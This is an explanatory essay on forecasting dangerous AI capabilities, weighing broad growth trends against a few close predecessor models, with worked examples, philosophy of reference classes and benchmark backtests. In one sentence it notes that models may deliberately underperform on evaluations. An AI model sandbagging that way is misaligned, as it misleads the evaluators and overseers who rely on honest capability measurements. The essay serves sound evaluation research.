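# Choosing between broad and narrow base rates when forecasting AI capabilities

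## The forecasting problem and the terms it needs

Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities means estimating, before a new model is tested, how well it will do at things that could cause serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. Forecasters draw on broad trends and close analogues. A broad trend is a regularity across many models, such as the rise in general ability with release date or with the computing power used in training. Close analogues are past models or evaluations that share a developer, a training method or a skill with the one being forecast. The trend rests on plenty of data but may not fit the new model. The analogues fit it better, but there are usually only a few of them, so their average score is noisy.

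OpenAI faced the problem in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, mentions preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more tests, the company had concluded that Astra met it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step.

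The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expected its hardest cyber test to last much longer than it did. The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12, and quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Someone forecasting from GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have seen only failures, which give little information about how close that model came to breaking in.

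### Tests, thresholds and elicitation

Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, calls a capability dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", and describes the threshold as a gate beyond which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists dangerous capabilities including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. It describes the science of evaluating these capabilities as "not fully mature".

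Developers test models at several levels of effort, and *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), describes the common ones. The least demanding method compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of earlier models. If the new model does consistently worse than one that its developer has already judged safe to release, that comparison may be enough. A more demanding assessment looks for bottlenecks. For example, if experts think novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skill, evaluators check whether the model can make up for it. In the most demanding assessments, evaluators simulate a large part of an attack and measure how much better novices do with the model than without it.

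A quick comparison of models' general test scores is already a kind of forecast, since it infers a dangerous skill from scores that tend to rise with it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this inference can fail when two models score similarly on general tests but one has improved in a narrow area that matters for harm.

Thresholds connect the tests to decisions. In their safety frameworks, developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards. Among the features that such policies share, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt deployment, or development itself, if a capability of concern emerges before the safeguards are ready. (METR is a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do.)

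One reason to forecast capabilities is that testing takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single run of its main evaluation. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that studies with human subjects can take months, while models advance week to week. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time before a release. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore proposes a regression that uses a new model's public benchmark scores to predict how much it would help someone do harm, with coefficients estimated from experiments on older models. Researchers would reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast exceeds a set level. Similarly, a developer using METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* would promise to work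 out scaling laws that forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed the thresholds.

Every score also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts and computing budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but AISI says it understates what the models can do. On its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably still improve beyond that. Models may also score low because they refuse to answer or deliberately underperform. A forecast that a model "will score 170" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the elicitation, and earlier models' scores help only if testers tried about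 as hard with them.

### Time horizons

Much of the evidence on trends comes in the form of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks, times them, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the chance of success against task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve for a model $j$ as

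$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta_j \log_2 t$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $p_j(t)$ is the model's chance of completing it, $\alpha_j$ rises with the model's ability, and $\beta_j$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}$. At 80% the left side is about 1.39, and the horizon comes out shorter, at $2^{(\alpha_j-1.39)/\beta_j}$.

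A time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and a model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. A 50% horizon doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of succeeding at every task of that length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

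Some forecasters instead use a capability index, a single score for general ability estimated from many benchmarks. An index uses more evidence than a time horizon, but its scores have no everyday meaning.

### Why a growth rate can be a base rate

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Any model belongs to many reference classes, such as all models, all models from the same developer, and all models that had the same kind of training. Philosophers have proposed rules for choosing among them.

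A base rate is usually a frequency, such as the share of past projects that ran late. Frequencies are of little use for forecasting a quantity that keeps rising. If no model has yet had a 20-hour horizon, the frequency of 20-hour horizons among past models is zero, and it will stay zero until a model reaches one. But the proportional increase may repeat from one period to the next. If horizons have doubled about every six months for several years, each six-month period is a past case in which the horizon doubled. On a logarithmic scale, this history is a straight line whose slope is the base rate.

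*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a real example. In January 2026 the longest 50% horizon that METR had measured was about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and at that long-run rate the longest would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth looked as if it might be faster, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. By March Cotra thought the forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead. The recent rate was nearer to the truth, even though it was based on only a few models and the long-run rate was based on years of data.

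An advantage of growth rates over levels is that some measurement errors cancel out. If METR's timings made every task look twice as long as it is, every model's measured horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR's stronger experts worked on the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time.

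A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress, because equal multiples of task length can differ in how much harder they make a task for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, using 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

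The estimated growth rate can also be wrong, and small differences compound. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon on its cyber tasks doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the earlier rate and about 5.9 at the later one. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

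### An invented case

The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers. A developer is about to finish a new model, and someone has to say how it will score on a scale of cyber capability. Points on the scale add and subtract, as the logarithms of time horizons would. The evidence is this:

- The broad trend across all models predicts a score of 160.
- The new model's three closest predecessors, from the same family, scored on average 8 points above what the trend predicted for them.
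- Individual models of one family scatter around the family's average with a standard deviation of 6.
- The threshold that worries the developer is 175.

A model's offset is its score minus the trend's prediction, so the three predecessors have an average offset of +8. The within-class scatter, σ, is 6. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat σ and the trend line as known exactly.

The trend alone gives a forecast of 160, which is 15 points, or two and a half standard deviations, below the threshold. Adding the family's average offset raises the forecast to 168, which is 7 points, or a little more than one standard deviation, below the threshold. A developer might reasonably go ahead with its plans given the first forecast, but would probably want to test early given the second.

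### Bias, variance and the break-even point

Statisticians often judge an estimate by its expected squared error, which splits into two parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far off the estimate would be on average over many repetitions of the exercise. Variance measures how much the estimate would change from one repetition to the next. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, with no cross term, because the estimate's deviations from its own mean average out to zero.

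The family's true offset, θ, is the average offset we would find if we could test an unlimited number of models from the family, and nobody can observe it. Using the trend alone means guessing that θ is zero. That guess never changes, so it has zero variance, but it is always off by θ, so its squared error is θ².

The average of the three predecessors, by contrast, has no bias if the three are a fair sample of the family, but it does have variance, because the three may happen to be good or bad models. One model's offset has a variance of 6² = 36, so the average of three independent offsets has a variance of 36/3 = 12.

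The trend therefore estimates the family's average better than the analogues do when θ² is less than 12, that is, when the true offset is less than about 3.5 points in either direction. The analogues' squared error is 12, while the trend's is 4 if the true offset is 2 and 64 if it is 8. The break-even offset equals 6 divided by the square root of the number of analogues, so it falls slowly as analogues are added, from 6 points with one analogue to about 1.9 with ten.

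A forecaster cares more about the new model than about its family's average, and the new model will differ from that average. This scatter adds 36 to both squared errors, which leaves the break-even point unchanged but affects how much a wrong choice increases the typical miss. If the family sits on the trend, the typical miss is 6.9 points (the square root of 48) using the analogues and 6 using the trend. If the family sits 8 points above the trend, the typical miss is still 6.9 using the analogues but 10 using the trend. Wrongly trusting the three analogues therefore adds only about 0.9 points to the typical miss here, while the error from wrongly trusting the trend grows as the family gets further from it.

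The break-even rule applies to the true offset. The observed offset of 8 is only an estimate of it, with a standard error of about 3.5 (the square root of 12). Although 8 is well above the break-even value of 3.5, the range within two standard errors is roughly 1 to 15, which includes values for which the trend would have been the better choice.

Applying the break-even point to the observed average, and using the analogues whenever that average is more than 3.5 points from the trend, also fails. If the true offset is 2, the trend is the better guide. But if the scatter follows a bell curve, the average of three models will still land outside the 3.5-point band about 39% of the time, and a forecaster following the rule will then use the analogues precisely when chance has moved their average away from the true value. The forecaster needs an estimate of how far families usually differ from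 the trend, which is the between-class spread, τ. With that estimate, the forecaster can weight each source instead of choosing between them.

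## Picking one reference class or combining several

Forecasters who use a base rate treat an outcome's frequency in a reference class as its probability for any one member. Philosophers call this step direct inference. Williamson (2022) gives an example in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*. If a survey shows that 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, and all we know about Cheesewright is that he is 21, we should put his chance of developing a cough within a year at about 17%.

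But Cheesewright also belongs to narrower classes, whose members resemble him more closely, though we usually know the frequencies in those classes less precisely. Philosophers call this the conflict of narrowness and precision. Forecasters face it when they choose between the broad trend and three close predecessors.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The English logician John Venn described the conflict in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Someone estimating how long John Smith will live could use figures for Englishmen. But Smith also comes from a particular part of England and lives in a particular province of British India, and most such facts have some bearing on his health. Venn saw only a practical reason to stop narrowing the class. Once we combine enough facts about Smith, hardly anyone else shares them all, and statistics depends on averages over large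 numbers.

Hans Reichenbach turned this into a rule in 1935. He said we should use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled", so for a man of 21 with tuberculosis we should look at 21-year-olds with tuberculosis. The result depends heavily on what counts as reliable, and the rule doesn't specify how many cases are enough. In our invented case, the forecast is 168 if three predecessors are enough and 160 if they aren't.

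Overlapping classes cause a different problem. A new model may share its developer with one group of past models and its training method with another. Reichenbach advises using the models in both groups, and collecting more data if there are none. But if the new model is the first from that developer to use that method, there is no such data to collect. Thorn (2019) argues in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* that we can often draw a useful conclusion anyway.

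Roth and Tolbert (2025) retell a puzzle in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that shows how reference classes can conflict. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid to get in. Ten are current or former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only person in both groups. His chance of having paid is 1% based on the whole crowd, 90% based on the Scouts and 67% based on the Canadians, and we have no data on other Canadian Scouts.

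In this version, though, we can work out from the counts that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one payer must be a Canadian Scout, and Alfred is the only one. This argument would fail if eleven or more people had paid. Still, we can use figures for two overlapping classes to learn something about the overlap, even when we have no observations from it.

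Williamson shows that Reichenbach's rule also conflicts with ordinary probability theory. Suppose we know that 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough, and that 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do. While we don't know whether Cheesewright, who is 21, has tuberculosis, the rule gives 17%. If we learn that he has it, the rule gives 97%. If we learn that he doesn't, the narrowest class with statistics is still 21-year-olds, so the rule gives 17% again. But our estimate before finding out has to be an average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely he is to have tuberculosis. That average is above 17% unless the probability of tuberculosis is zero.

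The natural fix is to estimate less than 17% for a 21-year-old without tuberculosis, because the class average includes people who have it. Williamson objects that this makes the rule too easy to defeat. Anyone can truthfully say that Cheesewright lacks some unspecified factor that makes coughs more likely, and 17% is then too high by an unknown amount.

Forecasters of AI models are often in this position. If some of the three predecessors had extra training on security tasks and the new model did not, their average offset of +8 is probably too high for the new model, and forecasters can't tell by how much from the average alone.

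### Precision and specificity

Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng tried to make the choice exact in *Uncertain Inference* (2001). They allow a frequency to be an interval, such as 0.2 to 0.6, and compare the interval for the broad class with the interval for the narrow one:

- **Criterion of specificity.** If neither interval lies inside the other, use the narrow class.
- **Criterion of precision.** If one interval lies inside the other, use the tighter interval, even when it belongs to the broad class.

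For overlapping classes, they take the whole range that covers both intervals.

The criterion of precision keeps vague information about a narrow class from replacing good information about a broad one. For example, if the frequency is 0.5 in the broad class and somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 in the narrow class, 0.5 is a sensible estimate.

However, a tiny change in the evidence can produce a very different answer, as the philosopher Christian Wallmann has pointed out. Suppose the narrow frequency lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If the broad frequency is 0.20, just inside that interval, the answer is exactly 0.20. If the broad frequency is 0.19, just outside it, the answer is the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.6. In another of Wallmann's examples, which has five nested classes, moving one end of one interval from 0.19 to 0.20 changes the answer from between 0.4 and 0.8 to between 0.21 and 0.22.

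The same thing happens if we apply the criteria to our invented case. The trend corresponds to an offset of zero, which lies outside the predecessors' two-standard-error range of about 1 to 15, so by the criterion of specificity we use the family and forecast 161 to 175. If the predecessors' average had been 6.9, the range would just have included zero, and by the criterion of precision we would have forecast exactly 160. With an average of 7.0, the range would have excluded zero, and we would have forecast a range centred on 167. A difference of a tenth of a point in three models' average score shouldn't move the centre of the forecast by 7 points.

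The criteria also don't depend on where in the narrow interval the broad frequency falls. In a 1987 example by the philosopher M. Stone, the Ace Urn Company orders balls for its urns, 51% of them red and the rest black. Its Taiwan division orders somewhere between 1% and 52% red. We draw a ball from an urn made in Taiwan and win a prize if we guess its colour. Since 51% lies inside the interval, the criterion of precision gives a 51% chance of red, so we should guess red. But red is in the minority for every percentage from 1 to 49, so black is the better guess.

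### Why a narrower class can be more accurate

The preference for narrow classes has a mathematical justification, which Thorn sets out in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*. It uses scoring rules, which give a forecaster a score based on the probability stated and on what then happened. Write $S(r,1)$ for the score for stating probability $r$ when the event occurs, and $S(r,0)$ for the score when it doesn't, with higher scores better. A scoring rule is proper if, for every actual belief $s$ and every alternative $r$,

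$$s\,S(s,1) + (1-s)\,S(s,0) \;\ge\; s\,S(r,1) + (1-s)\,S(r,0)$$

In other words, forecasters can never expect to do better by stating something other than what they believe.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Absolute error is not proper, since the same person expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, which rewards exaggeration.

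Thorn's theorem compares forecasting policies that give the same probability to any two cases the forecaster can't tell apart. Under any proper scoring rule, none of these policies beats using the frequency in the most specific class the forecaster can distinguish. Suppose 50 of 100 models pass a test. Developer A made 50 of the models, and 40 of those pass; developer B made the other 50, and 10 of those pass. Forecasting 50% for every model gives a total squared error of 25, while forecasting 80% for A's models and 20% for B's gives 16.

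Thorn's result holds for forecasts about every member of the population, or about members chosen at random, and it assumes that the forecaster knows each class's frequency exactly. Three predecessors don't tell us their family's average exactly. Without that assumption, the advice to narrow the class would lead to an absurd result, because the narrowest class contains only the new model, and its frequency is what we are trying to forecast.

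A version of the theorem covers unknown frequencies. The forecaster lists the values the narrow frequency might have, assigns each a probability, and uses the weighted average, called the expected frequency. This policy has the best expected accuracy only according to the probabilities the forecaster assigned, so the difficulty is finding those probabilities.

### Estimating the narrow frequency from the broad one

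Thorn's first method finds how likely each possible base rate is by counting. Company B has 100 soldiers, of whom 25 are non-commissioned officers (NCOs). Bill belongs to its ten-person command unit, and we know only that either 20% or 30% of the unit are NCOs. The method counts the ways to pick 2 of the 25 NCOs with 8 of the other 75 soldiers, and the ways to pick 3 NCOs with 7 others. Slightly more than half of these groups contain two NCOs, so Bill's chance of being an NCO is just under 25%.

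Wallmann found that the method, though its answer looks reasonable in that case, goes wrong when the possible values are further apart. Suppose the unit's share of NCOs is either 20% or some higher figure. If the higher figure is 40%, the method gives Bill about a 27% chance of being an NCO. Raising that figure to 50%, 60% or 70% lowers his chance to about 25%, 22% or 20%, even though the unit might then have more NCOs. In larger groups, the narrow class can have almost no effect on the answer. With 1,000 soldiers and a unit of 100 whose share of NCOs lies anywhere from 20% to 40%, the answer is 25.7%, and it stays there if we raise the upper limit to 100%.

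Wallmann traces the fault to treating the command unit as a random sample of soldiers. Almost all large random subsets resemble the whole. If 250 of 1,000 soldiers are NCOs, about 95% of the possible groups of 100 contain between 17 and 33. But people rarely choose reference classes at random. They pick them because they expect the members to differ from everyone else, and they are often right. Smoking rates in the United States, for example, vary strongly with age, education and poverty. Similarly, we group AI models by developer and training method because we think these affect what the models can do. If we grouped them by the first letter of their names, we would expect each large group's average to be close to the trend.

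Thorn, in *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, accepts the objection when frequencies come from samples, credits it to Wallmann, and revises the method. In one example, 80% of a class of 10,000 have some trait, and a sample makes it practically certain that the share in a subclass of 1,000 is between 45% and 55%. The original method gives 54.97%, near the top of that range, although the sample suggests a share near the middle.

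The revised method combines the broad frequency with the sample, giving the sample more weight as it grows. If about 20% of Bavarian voters chose a party, and 40 of 100 sampled voters in Nuremberg did, the method puts the party's expected share in Nuremberg between 35.7% and 39.4%. If 400 of 1,000 sampled voters did, the range is 38.6% to 39.9%. Very small samples leave much more uncertainty. If the broad frequency is 50% and neither of two sampled members has the trait, the range is 18% to 35%.

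### A Bayesian solution

Wallmann's own solution is to start from how much useful subclasses usually vary. Suppose we collect many subclasses that people actually use for forecasting, and record how often each possible frequency turns up among them. This gives a prior distribution, which describes how likely each value is before we look at the sample. Bayes' theorem then updates it:

$$P(v_i \mid D) = \frac{p_i\,L(D \mid v_i)}{\sum_j p_j\,L(D \mid v_j)}$$

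Here $v_i$ is a possible frequency in the narrow class, $p_i$ is its prior probability, and $L(D \mid v_i)$ is the chance of getting the sample $D$ if $v_i$ is the true frequency. The forecast is the average of the possible frequencies, weighted by their updated probabilities. If 8 of 16 sampled members have the trait, the sample is about 3,500 times as likely with a true frequency of 0.5 as with one of 0.1. Unlike Kyburg and Teng's criteria, the calculation distinguishes values near the middle of an interval from values near its edge.

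An illustration with invented numbers shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose the broad frequency is 25%, and subclass frequencies vary around it with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, following a beta distribution (a standard curve for proportions). The forecast depends on the size of the sample from the narrow class:

| Sample from the narrow class | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
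| 2 of 4 | 31% |
| 8 of 16 | 39% |
| 80 of 160 | 48% |

The forecast moves smoothly from the broad frequency towards the sample's 50%. It also depends on how much subclasses vary. If their standard deviation were 19 percentage points, the sample of 8 in 16 would give a forecast of 45%.

Wallmann adds the principle that data from the narrow class should get more weight than the broad class. This doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem. With 2 of 4 cases in the narrow class, the forecast is much nearer to the broad rate of 25% than to the narrow rate of 50%, which seems right for so small a sample.

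Wallmann also leaves a larger gap by not working out the prior distribution for any real subject. One could estimate it by surveying the subclasses that people use. For AI models, this would mean finding out how far past model families deviated from the trend. The forecaster would then have to decide which families to include, such as only recent ones or only those from leading developers. This is the reference class problem again, applied to families instead of individual models.

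Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that no informative account of probability escapes the reference class problem. The problem is most obvious for people who define probability as frequency. But those who define it as a physical tendency have to specify which set-up has the tendency, and those who define it as the support that evidence gives to a claim have to specify the evidence. Treating probability as personal belief, and allowing any beliefs that are consistent with one another, avoids the problem but gives no guidance. As Williamson points out, this view permits any degree of confidence that Cheesewright will get a cough, even after we have seen the survey.

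Hájek's argument doesn't make every choice of reference class equally good, and choosing between classes of classes may matter less than choosing between the classes themselves. In the invented example, changing the spread from 12 points to 19 moved the forecast by 6 points, while switching from the broad frequency to the sample frequency would have moved it by 25.

### Forecasting many cases at once

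Roth and Tolbert think the problem shrinks when we make many forecasts. They imagine a hospital that predicts which of its thousands of patients will need to return. Its forecasts are consistent with a reference class if the average forecast within that class is within some tolerance of the share of patients who come back. The forecasts are multicalibrated if they are consistent with every class in a long list, including overlapping ones such as men, smokers and people over 70.

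The procedure is to find a class where the average forecast is wrong, adjust the forecasts there, and repeat. Each correction reduces the squared error by at least a fixed amount, and the squared error can't fall below zero, so the procedure has to end.

Differences between two forecasting systems' predictions can be used to improve the systems. Suppose one system predicts an average return rate of 30% for a large group of patients, and another predicts 20%. Whatever the true rate is, at least one of them is off by 5 points or more. The hospital can find out which and improve it. Two systems therefore can't keep making very different predictions for many patients while fitting the data equally well.

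This needs far more data than forecasters of AI models have. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 data points would make two fairly good systems agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases. Even for agreement within 20 points on 80% of cases, their formula gives about 260. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of time horizons covered only 26 models.

Counting tasks instead of models doesn't help much. The 228 tasks and 26 models make nearly 6,000 pairs, which might be enough to calibrate forecasts of success on individual tasks by models like those 26. But the data contain only 26 examples of how models differ, and if a new model's training makes it unusually good at cyber attacks, it will probably do better than expected on many cyber tasks at once. The method also assumes that future cases come from the same population as past ones, whereas developers build new models to be better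 than old ones. A forecast about one new model is a single forecast, and Roth and Tolbert themselves say that scale doesn't solve the problem for single forecasts.

The two methods that work with small samples, Thorn's revised method and Wallmann's, combine the two classes. A rule that picks a single class must at some point switch to the other, even if the evidence has barely changed. In our invented case, a combined forecast would fall between the trend's 160 and the family's 168, depending on how much weight three noisy scores deserve.

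## Making the broad estimate from compute, dates and general capability indexes

Forecasters usually build a broad estimate in three steps. They start with something they know before testing the model, such as its release date or training compute (the number of calculations used to train it). They then predict the model's general capability from a straight line fitted to past models. Finally, they convert general capability into a score on the test they care about, using an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%.

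Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) write the line and the curve as

$$z = cx + d \qquad\qquad y = \sigma(ez + f), \quad \text{where } \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $x$ is the date or the compute, $z$ is general capability, $y$ is the test score, and the forecaster chooses $c$, $d$, $e$ and $f$ to fit past models.

The trend's prediction of 160 in our invented case could be calculated as follows. Suppose new models averaged 150 for general capability at the start of the year, and the average has been rising by 15 points a year. For a model due eight months into the year, the trend predicts 150 + 15 × 8/12 = 160. If typical models score the same on the cyber scale as on the general one, the prediction for cyber capability is also 160.

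### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale for general capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They model the score of a model $m$ on a benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. It is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, and low when they range from easy to very hard. Two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 140, show the effect of the slope:

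| Model's capability | Score with slope 0.1 | Score with slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 5% |
| 140 | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 73% | 95% |
| 160 | 88% | 99.8% |

We can apply the same formula to our invented case. If a set of cyber tasks has a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 160 would pass about 38% of them, and a model at 168 about 57%.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They could still put all the models on one scale because the benchmarks had models in common. If one model was run on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their scores on B link A and C. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to reproducing all the scores at once.

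The benchmark scores alone don't fix the index's scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which determines every other value. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks and has no maximum. Because Epoch AI refits everything when new results arrive, a model's index score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

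On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, which uses much smaller numbers, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about that size. To make the units easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts them into METR's time horizons:

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, this gives about three hours, compared with METR's own estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes.

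The conversion also magnifies uncertainty. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, but the ends of the interval give multipliers of about 5 and 12. Over three years, the multiplier ranges from about 150 to almost 1,700. Extrapolating this far assumes that the formula holds for models much stronger than those it was fitted to. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from the index with those that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap probably reflects the messier tasks in real research, but a forecaster of real attacks would face the same difficulty.

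### Testing the procedure on past models

Pimpale and colleagues tested six versions of the procedure on 38 existing models and six benchmarks, which covered instruction-following, mathematics, science questions and several kinds of reasoning. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then predicted the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting every version to all the earlier groups. This expanding window keeps later results out of each forecast.

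Two of the versions went straight from date or compute to the benchmark score. The other four first predicted one of two measures of general capability. One measure was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures how models differ. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The typical errors, on a scale where 1 is a perfect benchmark score, were:

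| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best version was therefore off by about 8 percentage points. These errors cover only frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every model with an earlier date or less compute.

Estimating general capability first helps partly because it lets the forecaster use more data. Few models are at the frontier, so Pimpale and colleagues had few data points for fitting the line. But they expected frontier and weaker models to follow the same curve from general capability to benchmark score, so they could fit that curve to all the models. A measure based on many tests is also less affected by one unusually good or bad result. And extending a line into the future makes more sense for general capability than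 for a benchmark score, which can't exceed 100%.

But an intermediate step doesn't always help. Predicting Elo from compute, then benchmark scores from Elo, gave the worst result. Elo ratings depend on which answers people prefer, and training compute may be a poor predictor of that. The result could also be due to chance, since few frontier models were available for testing.

Release date predicts the scores of frontier models well, even though it doesn't itself improve them. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that this is because it tracks both growth in compute and improvements in method. It predicts poorly for models in general, because developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones. When they predicted the scores of all models, the error was 0.146 using date, 0.102 using compute, 0.080 using Elo and 0.068 using the principal component.

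The idea of using the principal component came from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used benchmark results for existing models, rather than training a series of models of increasing size as in a traditional scaling law. They found that one component captured most of the variation, then used S-shaped curves to predict other scores. They could also relate compute to capability separately for each model family, since some developers get more from the same compute. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the disadvantage is that forecasters first need benchmark results from the new family. A family's compute curve also doesn't allow for better methods in later families.

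Some test windows in this backtest were as short as two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. The difference between 0.082 and 0.095 is also too small to settle which measure is better.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast three harder benchmarks where models work as agents with tools. They used date and Elo because nearly all public frontier models have both. For two of the benchmarks, they made separate forecasts for models with a simple set-up and with the best set-ups available.

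SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in Python software. The forecast for January 2026 was 54% with the simple set-up and 87% with the best ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a top score of 80.9% at the end of 2025, so the forecast for the best set-ups was about 6 points too high, within the typical error from the backtest. The median forecast in a survey on AI progress was similarly high, at 88%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* acknowledges that the scenario *AI 2027* was further off, with 85% predicted for mid-2025 and a best actual score of 74.5%.

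RE-Bench tests open-ended research in machine learning, and a score of 1 matches human experts. The forecast for the end of 2025 was 0.73, much too low compared with the best actual score of 1.13. Pimpale and colleagues had expected models to reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The survey's median forecast of 1.1 was almost exactly right.

The two RE-Bench figures aren't fully comparable. The forecast of 0.73 was based on runs in which METR made little effort to elicit the models' best performance. The rules for the final score, repeated on the prediction market *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, allowed tools and other ways to improve a model's performance. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for the growing use of computing power while models work on a task.

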